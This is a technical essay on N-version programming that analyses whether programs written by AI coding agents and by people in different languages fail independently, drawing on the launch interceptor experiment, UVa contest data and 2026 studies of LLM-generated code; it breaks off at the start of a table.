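The agents' versions failed on 387 inputs in a million on average, and the students' on about 700. We can't conclude from this that the agents wrote better programs, because a failure rate depends on the inputs tested, and Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly from the allowed range instead of following Boeing's profile.

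To test whether versions in different languages fail on different inputs, the researchers compared the failure vectors of every pair of versions written in different languages. They used a correlation coefficient, φ, which is 1 if two versions fail on exactly the same inputs and about 0 if their failures overlap only by chance. φ is undefined when either version never fails, which ruled out 615 of the 761 pairs. Of the remaining 146 pairs, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, 25 shared some of their failing inputs, and 40 shared none.

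Of the 81 exact matches across languages, 17 were between Pascal and Python, 32 between Pascal and Rust, and 32 between Python and Rust. In the published counts, 40 of the 64 same-language pairs (62%) also matched exactly, compared with 55% of cross-language pairs. The cross-language rate should have been far lower if changing the language had moved the failures to other inputs.

### Three points and the wrong circle

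The shared failures came mostly from one geometric calculation. Condition 9 of the specification is met if the data contain three points, a given number of places apart in the list, that can't fit within or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires that three points with the same spacing fit within a second circle. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the three points and compares its radius with the limit. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

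For a triangle whose angles are all 90 degrees or less, these are the same circle. If one angle is larger than 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which are almost in a line, are an example.

| Circle | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosing circle | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Circumcircle | (5, −12) | 13 |

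If the limit is 8, the three points fit. A program that uses the circumcircle compares 13 with 8 and reports that the points don't fit. The Pascal version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Claude Code first checks that no two points are farther apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. The largest distance here is 10 and the diameter is 16, so the points pass this check, and the program goes on to the circumcircle and gets the wrong answer.

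Such a program rarely fails, even though most random triangles have an angle above 90 degrees, because the condition is true if at least one set of three points is too spread out. If the data contain such a set, the answer is "true" whatever the program does with the others. This is the error masking that Bishop described. It may also explain why the fault appeared in conditions 9 and 14 but not to the same extent in condition 2, which applies the same test to consecutive points. Fifty points contain 48 consecutive triples, and one of them will often make the faulty program's answer correct. When the three points must be far apart in the sequence, there may be only one triple to check, so no other triple can mask the error.

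Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This is hard to accept for the circle, because the specification asks whether points can be "contained within or on a circle", which plainly includes points inside it. The agents understood the question but used the wrong formula. Of the four layers, the fault lies in the algorithm, and the formula is equally wrong in Pascal, Python and Rust. Knight and Leveson likewise blamed none of their students' shared faults on ambiguity or gaps in the specification.

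The specification contributes more to a second, smaller problem. Conditions 3 and 10 hold if three points form an angle less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The specification's glossary lets a program measure the angle in either direction, so it can measure a corner as 1 radian or as 2π − 1 radians. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because an angle lies below the first threshold exactly when its counterpart lies above the second.

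With six significant digits it can make a difference. Suppose that ε is 2.5 and the smaller angle is 0.641591.

| Measurement | Angle | Threshold | Result at six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller angle | 0.641591 | 0.641593 | Less, so the condition holds |
| Larger angle | 5.64159 | 5.64159 | Equal, so the condition doesn't hold |

Six significant digits extend to the sixth decimal place for a number below 1 but only to the fifth for a number between 1 and 10, so the larger pair loses the digit that distinguished the two numbers in the smaller pair. The reference program measures the smaller angle. Some versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger one, and Ron and colleagues counted them as failing wherever the answers differed. The glossary permits both methods, so these versions could equally be considered correct and the oracle too strict. Either way, the disagreement is unrelated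 to the programming language.

The remaining faults were similar. One version measured the distance to a line segment instead of the infinite line that the specification requires, another used a wrong formula for the radius of a circle, and some left out the rule that a condition can't hold when there are too few points. These faults appeared only in the Pascal and Python versions, while the Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Rust's strictness might partly explain this, but a wrong distance formula compiles in Rust too, and the numbers are small.

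### Why z is lower for the mixed group

One result seems at first to favour mixing languages. Ron and colleagues calculated z for each language separately and for all the versions together.

| Versions | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.30 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.93 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.69 |
| All three | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.20 |

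(Jones's recount in Shape of Code gives slightly different numbers for each language but the same large gaps.)

The mixed group has by far the lowest z. Ron and colleagues explain that it is more heterogeneous than the single-language groups, so coincident failures are relatively less concentrated. The lower z does not by itself show that mixing languages brings versions closer to independence, because it reflects a change in the expected number, while the observed number hardly moves, from 419 to 429.

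The statistic counts each input on which two or more versions fail once, however many fail. If the Pascal, Python and Rust versions all fail on the same 419 inputs, combining them into one group leaves the count at 419. But the expected number grows with the number of pairs of versions, because each pair adds another chance that two versions fail together by chance. The Pascal versions form 78 pairs, the Rust versions 136 and the Python versions 153, while the full group forms 1,128.

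The worst Python version accounts for most of the 115 coincident failures expected in the full group if versions fail independently. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and the other 47 versions failed 8,128 times in total, so its failures would coincide with theirs about 10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000 = 85 times. It raises the expected number for Python in the same way.

An artificial case illustrates the point without any difference between languages. The calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses only the published counts. Eight of the 17 Rust versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Adding two exact copies of all 17 gives 51 versions, 24 of them failing, with no new diversity.

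| Group | Expected | Observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Rust versions | 4.9 | 419 | 187 |
| The same versions three times over | 48 | 419 | 53 |

z drops by more than two thirds even though every added program is a copy. So a drop in z when groups are merged is not evidence that the groups' failures differ.

### One version in each language

A better test is to build systems that an engineer might use, in which three versions vote on the output. Some systems combine a Pascal, a Python and a Rust version, while others use three versions in the same language. The test compares how often each kind of trio contains a shared fault that defeats the vote.

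Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible trios but didn't separate them in this way. Their published counts are nevertheless enough to derive the answer. All of them fit a simple pattern:

- 18 versions, five in Pascal, five in Python and eight in Rust, fail on the same 419 inputs. Two of the 18 also have further failures of their own.
- One Pascal and one Python version share 10 other failing inputs. These are probably the Gemini versions with the larger angle.
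- No other input makes two versions fail.

This pattern reproduces the 429 coincident failures, the 81 exact matches across languages, the exact number of trios that never failed (11,844), and the average of 130.99 failures per trio. It is a reconstruction, not a published list, but so many numbers are unlikely to agree by accident.

There are 13 × 18 × 17 = 3,978 ways to choose one version per language. A shared fault produces a wrong majority in 1,265 of these trios because at least two of their members belong to the group of 18. The pair with the 10 other inputs adds 17 more.

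| Trio | Possible trios | Trios that fail on some input | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version per language | 3,978 | 1,282 | 32% |
| Three in the same language | 1,782 | 538 | 30% |
| – all Pascal | 286 | 90 | 31% |
| – all Python | 816 | 140 | 17% |
| – all Rust | 680 | 308 | 45% |

Requiring three languages brought no benefit here. Mixed trios did slightly worse than same-language trios, but the difference of two percentage points means little because it depends on how many versions in each language passed the acceptance tests. If the three languages are weighted equally, the average for same-language trios is 31%.

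The differences between the languages are larger. Eight of 17 Rust versions had the shared circle fault, compared with five of 18 in Python, so replacing a Rust version with a Python one would have helped on average. That advantage comes from choosing the language with fewer faulty versions, not from combining languages. It could also easily be luck, because each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, and another run might have given a different result. For the same reason, when a model got the circle right in Python and wrong in Rust, we can't tell whether the language made the difference or the model would have varied as much between two attempts in Python.

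The agent seems to have mattered more than the language. Codex was the only harness whose admitted versions, 11 of them, never failed, so any three of them would have made a perfect trio on these inputs, whatever their languages. But there was again only one attempt per configuration, and nobody could have known beforehand which agent to pick. Changing the agent didn't reliably prevent identical failures either. Of the 158 comparable pairs from different agents, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, the same percentage as for pairs in different languages.

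Before these results came out, engineers on a system safety mailing list argued over what to expect. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalled the explanation that people who learn in similar ways make the same oversights, and suspected that several language models might share a similar weakness. He wanted more research before anyone relied on the technique for safety. Jones (2026) replied in the same thread that using different models and programming languages reduces what the versions have in common.

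Ten days later, after seeing the new data, Jones instead wrote in Shape of Code that "mistakes and assumptions tend to be language independent" and that this small sample showed no significant difference between the languages. The finding fits his long-held belief that the choice of language is almost irrelevant to a program after its release, but he allows that a much larger sample might reveal a difference.

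### What voting still gained

Redundancy reduced failures despite the shared fault. Single versions failed on 387 inputs on average, while trios with majority voting failed on 131. The share that never failed was 56% for single versions and 68% for trios. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419.

If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Measured as redundancy effectiveness, voting achieved roughly 66% of the gain expected under independence, but the average trio still failed more than 400 times as often as predicted.

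The students' programs gained more from voting than the agents' did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that a trio had, on average, a PFD 19 times lower than a single version. For the agents' programs the factor is only 3, and much of that comes from the one version with 10,469 failures, which raises the average for single versions but is almost always outvoted in a trio. Littlewood and his colleagues repeated their calculation without the students' worst version, and the published counts are enough to do the same for the agents' programs.

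| Versions | Failures per million, single version | Failures per million, trio | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Students, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11 |
| Agents, all 48 | 387 | 131 | 3.0 |
| Agents, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4 |

The students all wrote in one language and still gained much more from voting. Their failures came from a variety of mistakes, many made by only one person, and voting removes the failures those cause. With the worst version excluded, nearly all the agents' failures come from the circle, which more than a third of the versions got wrong. The agents' programs, written in three languages using five harnesses and 23 models, failed in less varied ways than the 27 students' Pascal programs.

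Ron and colleagues see their result as support for Les Hatton, who argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions can be worth more than one excellent version, even if their failures are correlated. He also argued that voting helps more as the single versions get better. Littlewood and colleagues found that this broadly held when they removed more and more of the weaker student programs, but data from NASA's 20 Pascal versions suggested the opposite. The agents' programs give no reason to expect voting to help more as models improve. Better models may first stop making the mistakes they don't share, which would leave the ones they do.

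Voting among five versions instead of three would help a little. A vote among five fails on the 419 inputs if three or more of them have the circle fault. By the same reconstruction, the vote would fail on those inputs for 27% of all possible groups of five, compared with 31% of trios. A vote among all 48 versions would have been right on every input, because at most 18 were wrong at once. A large vote is only reliable on these inputs if fewer than half of the versions have the fault, and in Rust 47% already had it.

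These results all come from one unusual specification. It has been public since 1986, so the models' training data may include programs written for it, mistakes included. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the factors that could make the versions alike. The study used models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may use the right circle.

The problem also leaves almost no room for faults that depend on the programming language, such as the one that made a Java program fail at 113,383 but did not affect a Python program. It has no large whole numbers that could overflow, no text to process and no memory to manage, and its lists never hold more than 100 points. The specification also supplies the function for comparing decimal numbers, one of the places where versions in different languages might otherwise have disagreed.

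## The same contest problems solved by people and by models

With only one program per agent and language, as in the launch interceptor experiment, nobody can separate the effect of a language from chance. Doing so takes hundreds or thousands of programs per language, all written to the same specification. In 2003 Meine van der Meulen, a safety engineer who had just joined City University in London, looked for such a collection. In his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), he describes rejecting chess programs because they were too complicated, and rock, paper, scissors programs because they aren't meant to agree on an answer. He chose UVa Online Judge, the contest site with the 3n + 1 problem. Miguel Revilla, the mathematician at the University of Valladolid who created the site, gave him about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems.

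The contestants lived all over the world, and most were between 18 and 25. They wrote in C, C++, Java or Pascal. The site reported whether a program was right but not which input it failed on, and contestants often needed several attempts. Van der Meulen kept only each contestant's first submission, and only if it got at least one input right, because later attempts tend to repeat the contestant's earlier faults and final submissions are mostly correct. Some contestants copied, but results from a plagiarism detector suggested that they seldom copied wrong programs. The programs are small, from a few dozen to a few hundred lines, so the results apply to something like a single routine in a larger system.

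### What the ratio R measures

The studies of this archive express the gain from a second version as R, the average PFD of single versions divided by that of 1-out-of-2 pairs. An R of 1 means that the second version adds nothing. If the versions fail independently and each has a PFD of p, a pair fails with probability p², so

R = p / p² = 1/p.

If versions fail independently, R is therefore 100 at a PFD of 1% and 20,000 at a PFD of 0.005%. An R of 90 is close to independence in the first case and far below it in the second, so R is hard to interpret without the PFD. An R above 1/PFD means that the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

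To see how R changes with reliability, researchers discard the least reliable programs from a pool until the average PFD of the rest reaches a chosen value. Van der Meulen and Revilla compare this to testing, which tends to catch the worst programs first. For pairs of programs in two different languages, they filter each language's pool separately to the same average PFD.

The perfect programs stay in the pool throughout, so a high R can simply mean that faulty programs are rare. Suppose a share f of the programs have the same fault, which affects a share d of the inputs, and the other programs are perfect. The average PFD is f × d, and a pair fails with probability f² × d, so R = 1/f. If one program in a hundred has the fault, R is 100, even though the faulty programs all fail on the same inputs.

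### Human programs in C, C++ and Pascal

*The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2005) reported the first results on languages. It used three problems: 3n + 1; *Factovisors*, which is to determine whether m divides n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n); and *Prime Time*, which is to find the percentage of values of n² + n + 41 in a given range that are prime.

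In pools with a PFD above about 3%, versions failed almost independently, whatever their languages. Programs this unreliable leave little room for any other result. At a PFD of 30%, for example, R can only lie between 1 and 3.3 unless the correlation is negative. As the PFD dropped below 1%, the gain fell increasingly short of what independence would give, and R levelled off at between 10 and 100. Pairs of a C or C++ program with a Pascal program almost always did at least as well as the other pairs, including C with C++.

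In Factovisors, the R of these mixed pairs approached infinity at the lowest PFDs, because the last imperfect Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the last imperfect C and C++ programs. But only 71 people had tried the problem in Pascal, and 20 of their first attempts were neither perfect nor completely wrong. For Prime Time, there were seven such attempts. Van der Meulen and Revilla warned that the enormous gain might be an artefact of the filtering, which eventually leaves only a few kinds of fault in a pool, and they thought the evidence was too weak for a definite conclusion.

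They returned to the question with far more data in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008). For 3n + 1, they also identified the programs' faults. The 8,069 incorrect first submissions produced about a thousand different sets of outputs, but only a few of these were common. The counts reprinted in van der Meulen's thesis give these shares for each language.

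| First submissions to 3n + 1 | C | C++ | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,897 | 6,097 | 1,581 |
| Correct | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Prints 0 if the first number is larger, otherwise correct | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| Leaves out the last number of the range, with or without other faults | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The most common fault was to assume that the smaller number comes first. In each language, between 22% and 24% of programmers made exactly this mistake, and a third of the first submissions that the researchers classified had some form of it. Writing a second version in Pascal does not protect against this mistake, because Pascal programmers make it just as often.

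The fault in the last row does depend on the language. In C, a loop from m to n is written "for (i=m; i<=n; i++)", and typing "<" instead of "<=" drops the last number. The same loop in Pascal is "for i := m to n", which has no comparison to get wrong. The few Pascal programmers who lost the last number had either built the loop by hand with a different command or deliberately written a range too short.

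The two kinds of fault matter at different levels of reliability. In a pool with an average PFD of 5%, most failures come from mishandling the order of the inputs. At 0.5%, programs with that fault are no longer in the pool and loop faults are the main cause. At 0.05%, the main cause is mistakes in the cycle length of the number 1. Pairing C with Pascal helped most at PFDs between 0.1% and 1%, where loop faults were prominent.

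The second half of the study covered 60 more problems and added a control. Dividing programs into pools makes pairs look more diverse even if the division is arbitrary, especially if one of the pools is small. Van der Meulen and Revilla therefore split the programs at random into pools of the same sizes, 20 times for each problem, and measured how much better the language pools did than the random ones.

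| Pair | Gain relative to random pools |
|---|---|
| C with C | 0.95 |
| C++ with C++ | 0.97 |
| Pascal with Pascal | 0.97 |
| C with C++ | 1.02 |
| C++ with Pascal | 1.07 |
| C with Pascal | 1.13 |

As one would expect, pairs of the most similar languages gained least, but even the best pair gained only 13%. Adding a second version of any kind helped far more, with an average R of 135 for pools with a PFD between 0.01% and 0.1%. Van der Meulen and Revilla concluded that using different languages has a benefit, but that it "appears to be low".

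Averages also hide large differences between problems. In *Just the Facts*, a program must find the last nonzero digit of n!. The most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the same number, 9,375, so pairing two of them did not improve reliability. The judge accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer for 9,375, although the digit must be even.

A project can require its versions to differ in more than language. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) also required the two programs to differ in structure. According to Almeida and colleagues, Popov and colleagues judged structure by two standard measures, Halstead volume (which reflects how many symbols a program uses and how varied they are) and cyclomatic complexity (which counts the independent paths through it). These measures only roughly capture differences in method,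 since two programs of equal length and complexity can work quite differently. Some combinations of requirements did much better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains varied so much between requirements and between problems that Popov and colleagues rejected simple rules such as "the more diversity the better".

### Fourteen models attempt the problems

In July 2026, Almeida and colleagues repeated the archive analysis on human-written programs, adding Java. They used 15,295 programs for 3n + 1, 935 for Factovisors and 2,840 for Factors and Factorials, in which a program prints how often each prime number divides n!. All were written before programmers routinely used AI. The 2008 pattern held. Pairing C with C++ gained little and often did no better than pairing programs in one language, while pairing C++ with Java or Pascal gained more.

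They then gave the same problem statements, word for word, to 14 language models. Five were commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and nine were open-weight models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They requested 100 programs for each combination of model, language and temperature. As with the human programs, they dropped those that failed every test. The next table shows how many of the remaining, usable programs passed all the tests.

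| Problem | Tests | People | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 5,000 | 52% | 96% | 49% |
| Factovisors | 5,000 | 59% | 76% | 16% |
| Factors and Factorials | 99 | 74% | 12% | 32% |

People did much better than the models on Factors and Factorials. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models' programs broke the strict output format rules, even when their calculations were right. Misreading those rules would cause the same error in any programming language.

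For 3n + 1, Almeida and colleagues counted how many of the 5,000 inputs were hard, meaning that more than 20% of the programs failed on them. The count was 3,725 both for people and for the open-weight models. They don't identify the fault, but the test inputs point to one. The first number ran from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50. The first is larger in 99 cases if the second is 1, in 98 if it is 2, and so on down to 50 if it is 50, which adds up to exactly 3,725. So the hard inputs are almost certainly the ones with the larger number first, and the dominant fault is the old assumption that the smaller number comes first. This is an inference from the count, but it agrees with what van der Meulen and Revilla found when they examined the programs.

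About 43% of the human programs failed on these inputs, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. The commercial models may have followed the problem statement more closely, or their training data may have included solutions, since people have discussed this problem online for decades.

The tests also leave out the integer overflow that appears at 113,383. No sequence that starts at 100 or below exceeds 9,232, which fits into an ordinary integer in all four languages. The experiment therefore could not show any benefit from a language that handles large numbers better. Factovisors could show more, because 13! is already too big for a 32-bit integer, but C, C++ and Java programs that calculate it in that type all fail together.

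### How much the models gained from a second version

Almeida and colleagues first paired programs without regard to language. In 3n + 1, the models' programs gained much more from a second version than the human ones did. At a PFD of 0.0001, where independence would give an R of 10,000, the models' pairs reached 3,345 and the human pairs 168. For Factovisors, the human pairs had the higher R at a PFD of 0.00001 (212 to 119), but the models' pairs did at 0.000001 (657 to 330). For Factors and Factorials, the models' pairs did better at PFDs between 0.01 and 0.0001, and the human pairs did better at 0.00001.

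The figures at the far end need care, because many of them are almost equal to the number of perfect programs in the pool.

| Pool | PFD | Perfect programs | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors and Factorials, people | 0.00001 | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, models | 0.00001 | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C only | 0.00001 | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, C only | 0.00001 | 383 | 384 |
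| 3n + 1, models | 0.0000001 | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| 3n + 1, models, C++ only | 0.0000001 | 3,848 | 3,850 |

Almeida and colleagues don't comment on the match, but the explanation is simple. By this stage the filter has removed all but one or two imperfect programs, and no two of those left fail on the same input. The only joint failures in the calculation come from drawing the same program twice, which has a 1 in N chance in a pool of N programs, so R equals N. If the calculation excluded such draws, R would be infinite in all six rows.

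People led the models by 2,093 to 1,206 because they wrote a larger number of perfect programs, not because their faults were more varied. The comparison at a PFD of 0.0001 in 3n + 1 is more reliable. Programs paired with themselves account for less than a third of the models' joint failures there, and excluding these pairs would widen the models' lead.

### The case for language as a catalyst

Almeida and colleagues' boldest claim is that prescribing a language acts as an "effective catalyst for failure diversity" in programs written by models. Their main evidence comes from pairing C++ with Java programs for 3n + 1. At a PFD of 0.00005, these pairs reached an R of 44,378, while human pairs in the same two languages reached 193. Pairs drawn from all the models' programs, regardless of language, reached 4,790, so prescribing the two languages seems to multiply the gain by about nine.

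Raising the temperature had a much smaller effect. For pairs from the same temperature setting, R peaked at 3.5 in 3n + 1 and 4.7 in Factovisors, both at the highest setting, and stayed at about 1.15 in Factors and Factorials. Higher temperatures also reduced the number of usable programs, which in Factovisors fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that a model constructs the logic differently when asked for Java than when asked for C++, rather than just translating the same logic, and so avoids mistakes that programs in a single language share. This is plausible because a model has learned each language from different examples, and programmers in each language have their own habits for writing a loop or reading input. Their explanation would also fit the human results, in which similar languages gained least. The wide gap between the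 models' 44,378 and the 193 for people suggests that models might respond to the language more strongly than people do.

### What lies behind an R of 44,378

At a PFD of 0.00005, independent failures would give an R of 20,000. The C++ and Java pairs had an R more than twice that, so their programs failed together less than half as often as they would if their failures were independent. Such negative correlation is possible, but the number of failures involved matters when interpreting it.

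The models produced 3,848 perfect C++ programs and 3,636 perfect Java programs for this problem, which makes about 14 million pairs, each with 5,000 inputs. The published R corresponds to roughly 80 joint failures across all pairs and inputs, compared with about 175 expected if the programs failed independently. A single pair that fails together on 80 inputs could account for all of them. A second such pair would halve R and bring it close to the value for independence.

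The filtering also removed the most common fault, getting the order of the inputs wrong. A program with this fault fails on 3,725 inputs, and a single such program would raise the average PFD of either pool to about 0.0002, four times the chosen level, so neither pool can contain one. The figure of 44,378 therefore applies to the rare faults that remain. It does not show whether a second language protects against the misreading that people and open-weight models made most often.

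Commercial models wrote 118 of the imperfect Java programs but only 5 of the imperfect C++ programs, so the two pools differ in more than language. The failures that remain after filtering could come from different models in the two languages, and some of the apparent effect of changing the language may then come from changing the model. Pairing C++ and Java programs by the same model would separate the two effects, but Almeida and colleagues don't report this comparison.

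Even the ninefold advantage over the general pool arises partly because programs in the general pool can be paired with themselves. This can't happen when a C++ program is paired with one from a Java pool, but it seems to account for about 40% of the general pool's joint failures. Without those failures, the general pool's figure would rise from 4,790 to about 8,200, and the advantage would shrink from nine times to a little over five. Using random pools, as van der Meulen and Revilla did in 2008, would have dealt with this problem and shown how much such a figure varies by chance.

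The comparison with temperature is also unfair, because 3.5 and 4.7 come from all usable programs at a given setting, good and bad, while 44,378 comes from pools with nearly all failures removed. In a pool whose programs each fail on a quarter of the inputs, R would be only 4 even if the failures were independent.

Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates for such reliable pools need caution, because a single remaining type of fault can dominate and inflate the gain. Their even more extreme example is an R of over 2.9 million in 3n + 1, for pairs of a human program and one by an open-weight model. They call this value deceptive, and by the same kind of count as above, it rests on about one joint failure among all the pairs and inputs.

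The other problems show no comparable effect of language.

| Problem and languages | PFD | Models | People | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1, C++ with Java | 0.00005 | 44,378 | 193 | 20,000 |
| Factovisors, C++ with Java | 0.0001 | 349 | 817 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, C++ with Java | 0.0000005 | 2,151 | – | 2,000,000 |
| Factors and Factorials, C with Java | 0.0001 | 1,362 | – | 10,000 |
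| Factors and Factorials, C with C++ | 0.00005 | – | 282 | 20,000 |

A dash means that one of the languages had too few reliable programs for a comparison. In Factovisors, the two languages that did so well in 3n + 1 reached only 3% of the value for independence at a PFD of 0.0001, and the human pairs did better. Popov and colleagues had found the same variation between problems in 2012. A second language may well have helped the models in 3n + 1, but one extreme figure from one problem is weak support for a general claim about how models write programs. The researchers also compared only the programs' failures, not their algorithms, so they have no direct evidence that the models used different logic in different languages.

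### One program by a person and one by a model

Almeida and colleagues consider it more promising to pair a program written by a person with one written by a model. In 3n + 1 at a PFD of 0.0001, these mixed pairs had an R of 6,342, compared with 3,345 for two programs by models and 168 for two by people. In Factovisors at 0.00001, the figures were 407, 119 and 212 respectively. Drawing two programs at random from a single pool was much less effective, with an R of 561 in 3n + 1, because many of the pairs were two human programs. This is a good argument for deliberately taking the two versions from different sources, whether languages, models or people.

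The mixed pairs of a human program and a model's program have the same advantage as the pairs in two languages, since they never pair a program with itself. Excluding self-pairings would raise the figure for two models in 3n + 1 from 3,345 to about 4,700 and narrow the mixed pairs' lead.

Before any filtering, the gain was much smaller. In 3n + 1, pairing a model's program with a human one gave an R of about 2.34 at every temperature. Almeida and colleagues take this constancy as a sign of a fixed distance between human and AI reasoning, but the value also points to a shared fault. When the larger number comes first, 43% of human programs fail, and 1/0.43 is almost exactly 2.34. If the models' programs fail on those inputs too, their human partners fail with them 43% of the time, whatever the temperature. This would mean that the models with adjustable temperature were mostly making the same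 mistake as the people.

### When a weaker second version is worth having

Models also write some languages better than others. A program counted as unusable if it didn't compile, crashed, ran out of time or failed every test.

| Problem | Unusable in C, C++ and Java | Unusable in Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 15% | 66% |
| Factovisors | 24% | 67% |
| Factors and Factorials | 72% | 82% |

Even the commercial models, which almost never failed completely at 3n + 1 in the other three languages, produced unusable Pascal half the time. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of Pascal in the training data. The language itself isn't the cause, because only 27% of all human Pascal submissions to 3n + 1 were completely incorrect, compared with 53% of those in C.

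An unusable program does little harm, because the first few tests expose it. At these rates, someone who wants a working Pascal version of 3n + 1 needs only three requests on average. Programs that mostly work pose a greater risk. Among the usable 3n + 1 programs from open-weight models, 20% of those in Pascal were perfect, compared with 52% of those in the other languages. For the commercial models, the figures were 88% and 97%.

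The values of R don't reflect this disadvantage, because the method compares only pools with the same average PFD. Where the Pascal pool had too few good programs to match the others, the Pascal curves stop. An engineer has to choose from the available programs, and a candidate for the second version may be both less reliable than the alternative and more different from the first version.

In a made-up case, two Java programs are run on 10,000 inputs. Each fails on 100, and both fail on 40 of the same inputs. An engineer can add a third Java program, a weaker Pascal program, or a much weaker Pascal program.

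| Added program | Its own failures | Shared with each Java program | Shared with both at once | Failures of a pair with one Java program | Failures of a vote with both Java programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 100 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Weaker Pascal | 300 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Much weaker Pascal | 1,500 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 70 |

A 1-out-of-2 pair fails only when both programs fail on the same input. The Pascal program fails three times as often as the Java one but makes the pair four times as reliable. Even the program that fails on 15% of all inputs halves the pair's failures. A partner that failed at random on 40% of the inputs would do as well as the second Java program, since it would share 40 of the first one's 100 failures on average.

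This assumes that one correct version is enough. If the system compares two answers and stops when they differ, every failure that the versions don't share causes a needless stop. The system would stop 120 times with two Java programs, 380 times with a Java program and the weaker Pascal one, and 1,560 times with a Java program and the much weaker one.

A majority vote of three programs gains less than a pair does from including a program in a different language. The two Java programs fail together on 40 inputs, where they outvote any third program, however good it is. The third vote only matters on the 120 inputs where exactly one of the two fails. The third Java program fails on 20 of these, the weaker Pascal program on 10 and the much weaker one on 30. The vote therefore fails on 60 inputs with the third Java program, 50 with the weaker Pascal program and 70 with the much weaker one. In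 a pair, even the much weaker Pascal program would have been a better partner than another Java program.

To reduce the vote's failures further, the engineer has to replace one of the two remaining Java programs with one in a third language. If each pair of programs then shares 10 failures, 5 of them common to all three, the vote fails on only 20 inputs.

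## Twelve models, five languages and 224 problems

The gain from a second language varied too much among the three contest problems used by Almeida and colleagues for any of their figures to count as typical. In another study from July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira, Karthik Pattabiraman, Marco Vieira and João Campos collected programs for 224 problems from twelve language models in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Campos worked on both studies, yet one ranks language among the most useful ways to make versions differ and the other ranks it well below the choice of model.

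### Problems that models half solve

The problems come from two Japanese contest sites, AIZU and AtCoder. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) had already turned 1,651 of them into a benchmark and collected programs from six models. For the new study, the researchers wanted problems that models often solve in part, because programs that are entirely right or entirely wrong reveal little about coincident failures. They extended the test suites by mutating existing inputs and keeping those that reached new parts of the reference programs. Then they ran the *PROBE* programs on these tests and sorted the problems.

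| Reason for exclusion | Problems |
|---|---|
| Too hard: fewer than half the programs passed a third of the tests | 824 |
| Too easy: more than half the programs passed at least 95% of the tests | 342 |
| Reference solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines | 255 |
| More than one correct output | 6 |

On each of the 224 remaining problems, at least half of the earlier programs had failed more than 5% of the tests. The selection therefore favours common faults. A problem on which one program in a hundred has a rare fault would have been excluded as too easy, although such faults matter most to someone who needs very reliable software. The 3n + 1 problem would probably have been excluded too, because its solutions are short.

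Mutated inputs can break the limits in a problem statement, so the researchers generated new tests for the final set. One AI agent wrote scripts to generate inputs, and another checked the inputs against the limits. Both used GPT-5 mini, which was not among the twelve models studied. Human-written solutions served as the oracle. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The tests caught 86% of the small errors that the researchers planted in the reference programs.

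Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The three prompts were a baseline request for a solution, a "chain-of-thought" request to reason step by step first, and an "out-of-the-box" request for an unconventional solution. This produced 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 in total.

Three basic tests were used in place of acceptance testing, and 40.8% of programs failed at least one of them. Another 40.2% passed every test. The remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other, and the comparison of failures includes only these programs. Stricter and looser filters changed the number of programs but not the main conclusions.

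The model affected correctness far more than the language did. The share of fully correct programs ranged from 35% in C to 45% in Java, while across models it ranged from under 30% for the weakest to 80% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### A score for failing together

The researchers gave each pair of versions a co-failure score, which measures how far the number of shared failures departs from chance. Suppose that one version fails a of T tests, the other fails b, and both fail k of the same ones. If the failures of each were scattered at random over the tests, they would share ab/T on average. The score is

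z = (k − ab/T) / σ, with σ² = ab(T − a)(T − b) / (T²(T − 1)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the number of failures two versions would share by chance. If each version fails four of ten tests, they should share 1.6 failures on average, and σ is 0.8.

| Shared failures | Score |
|---|---|
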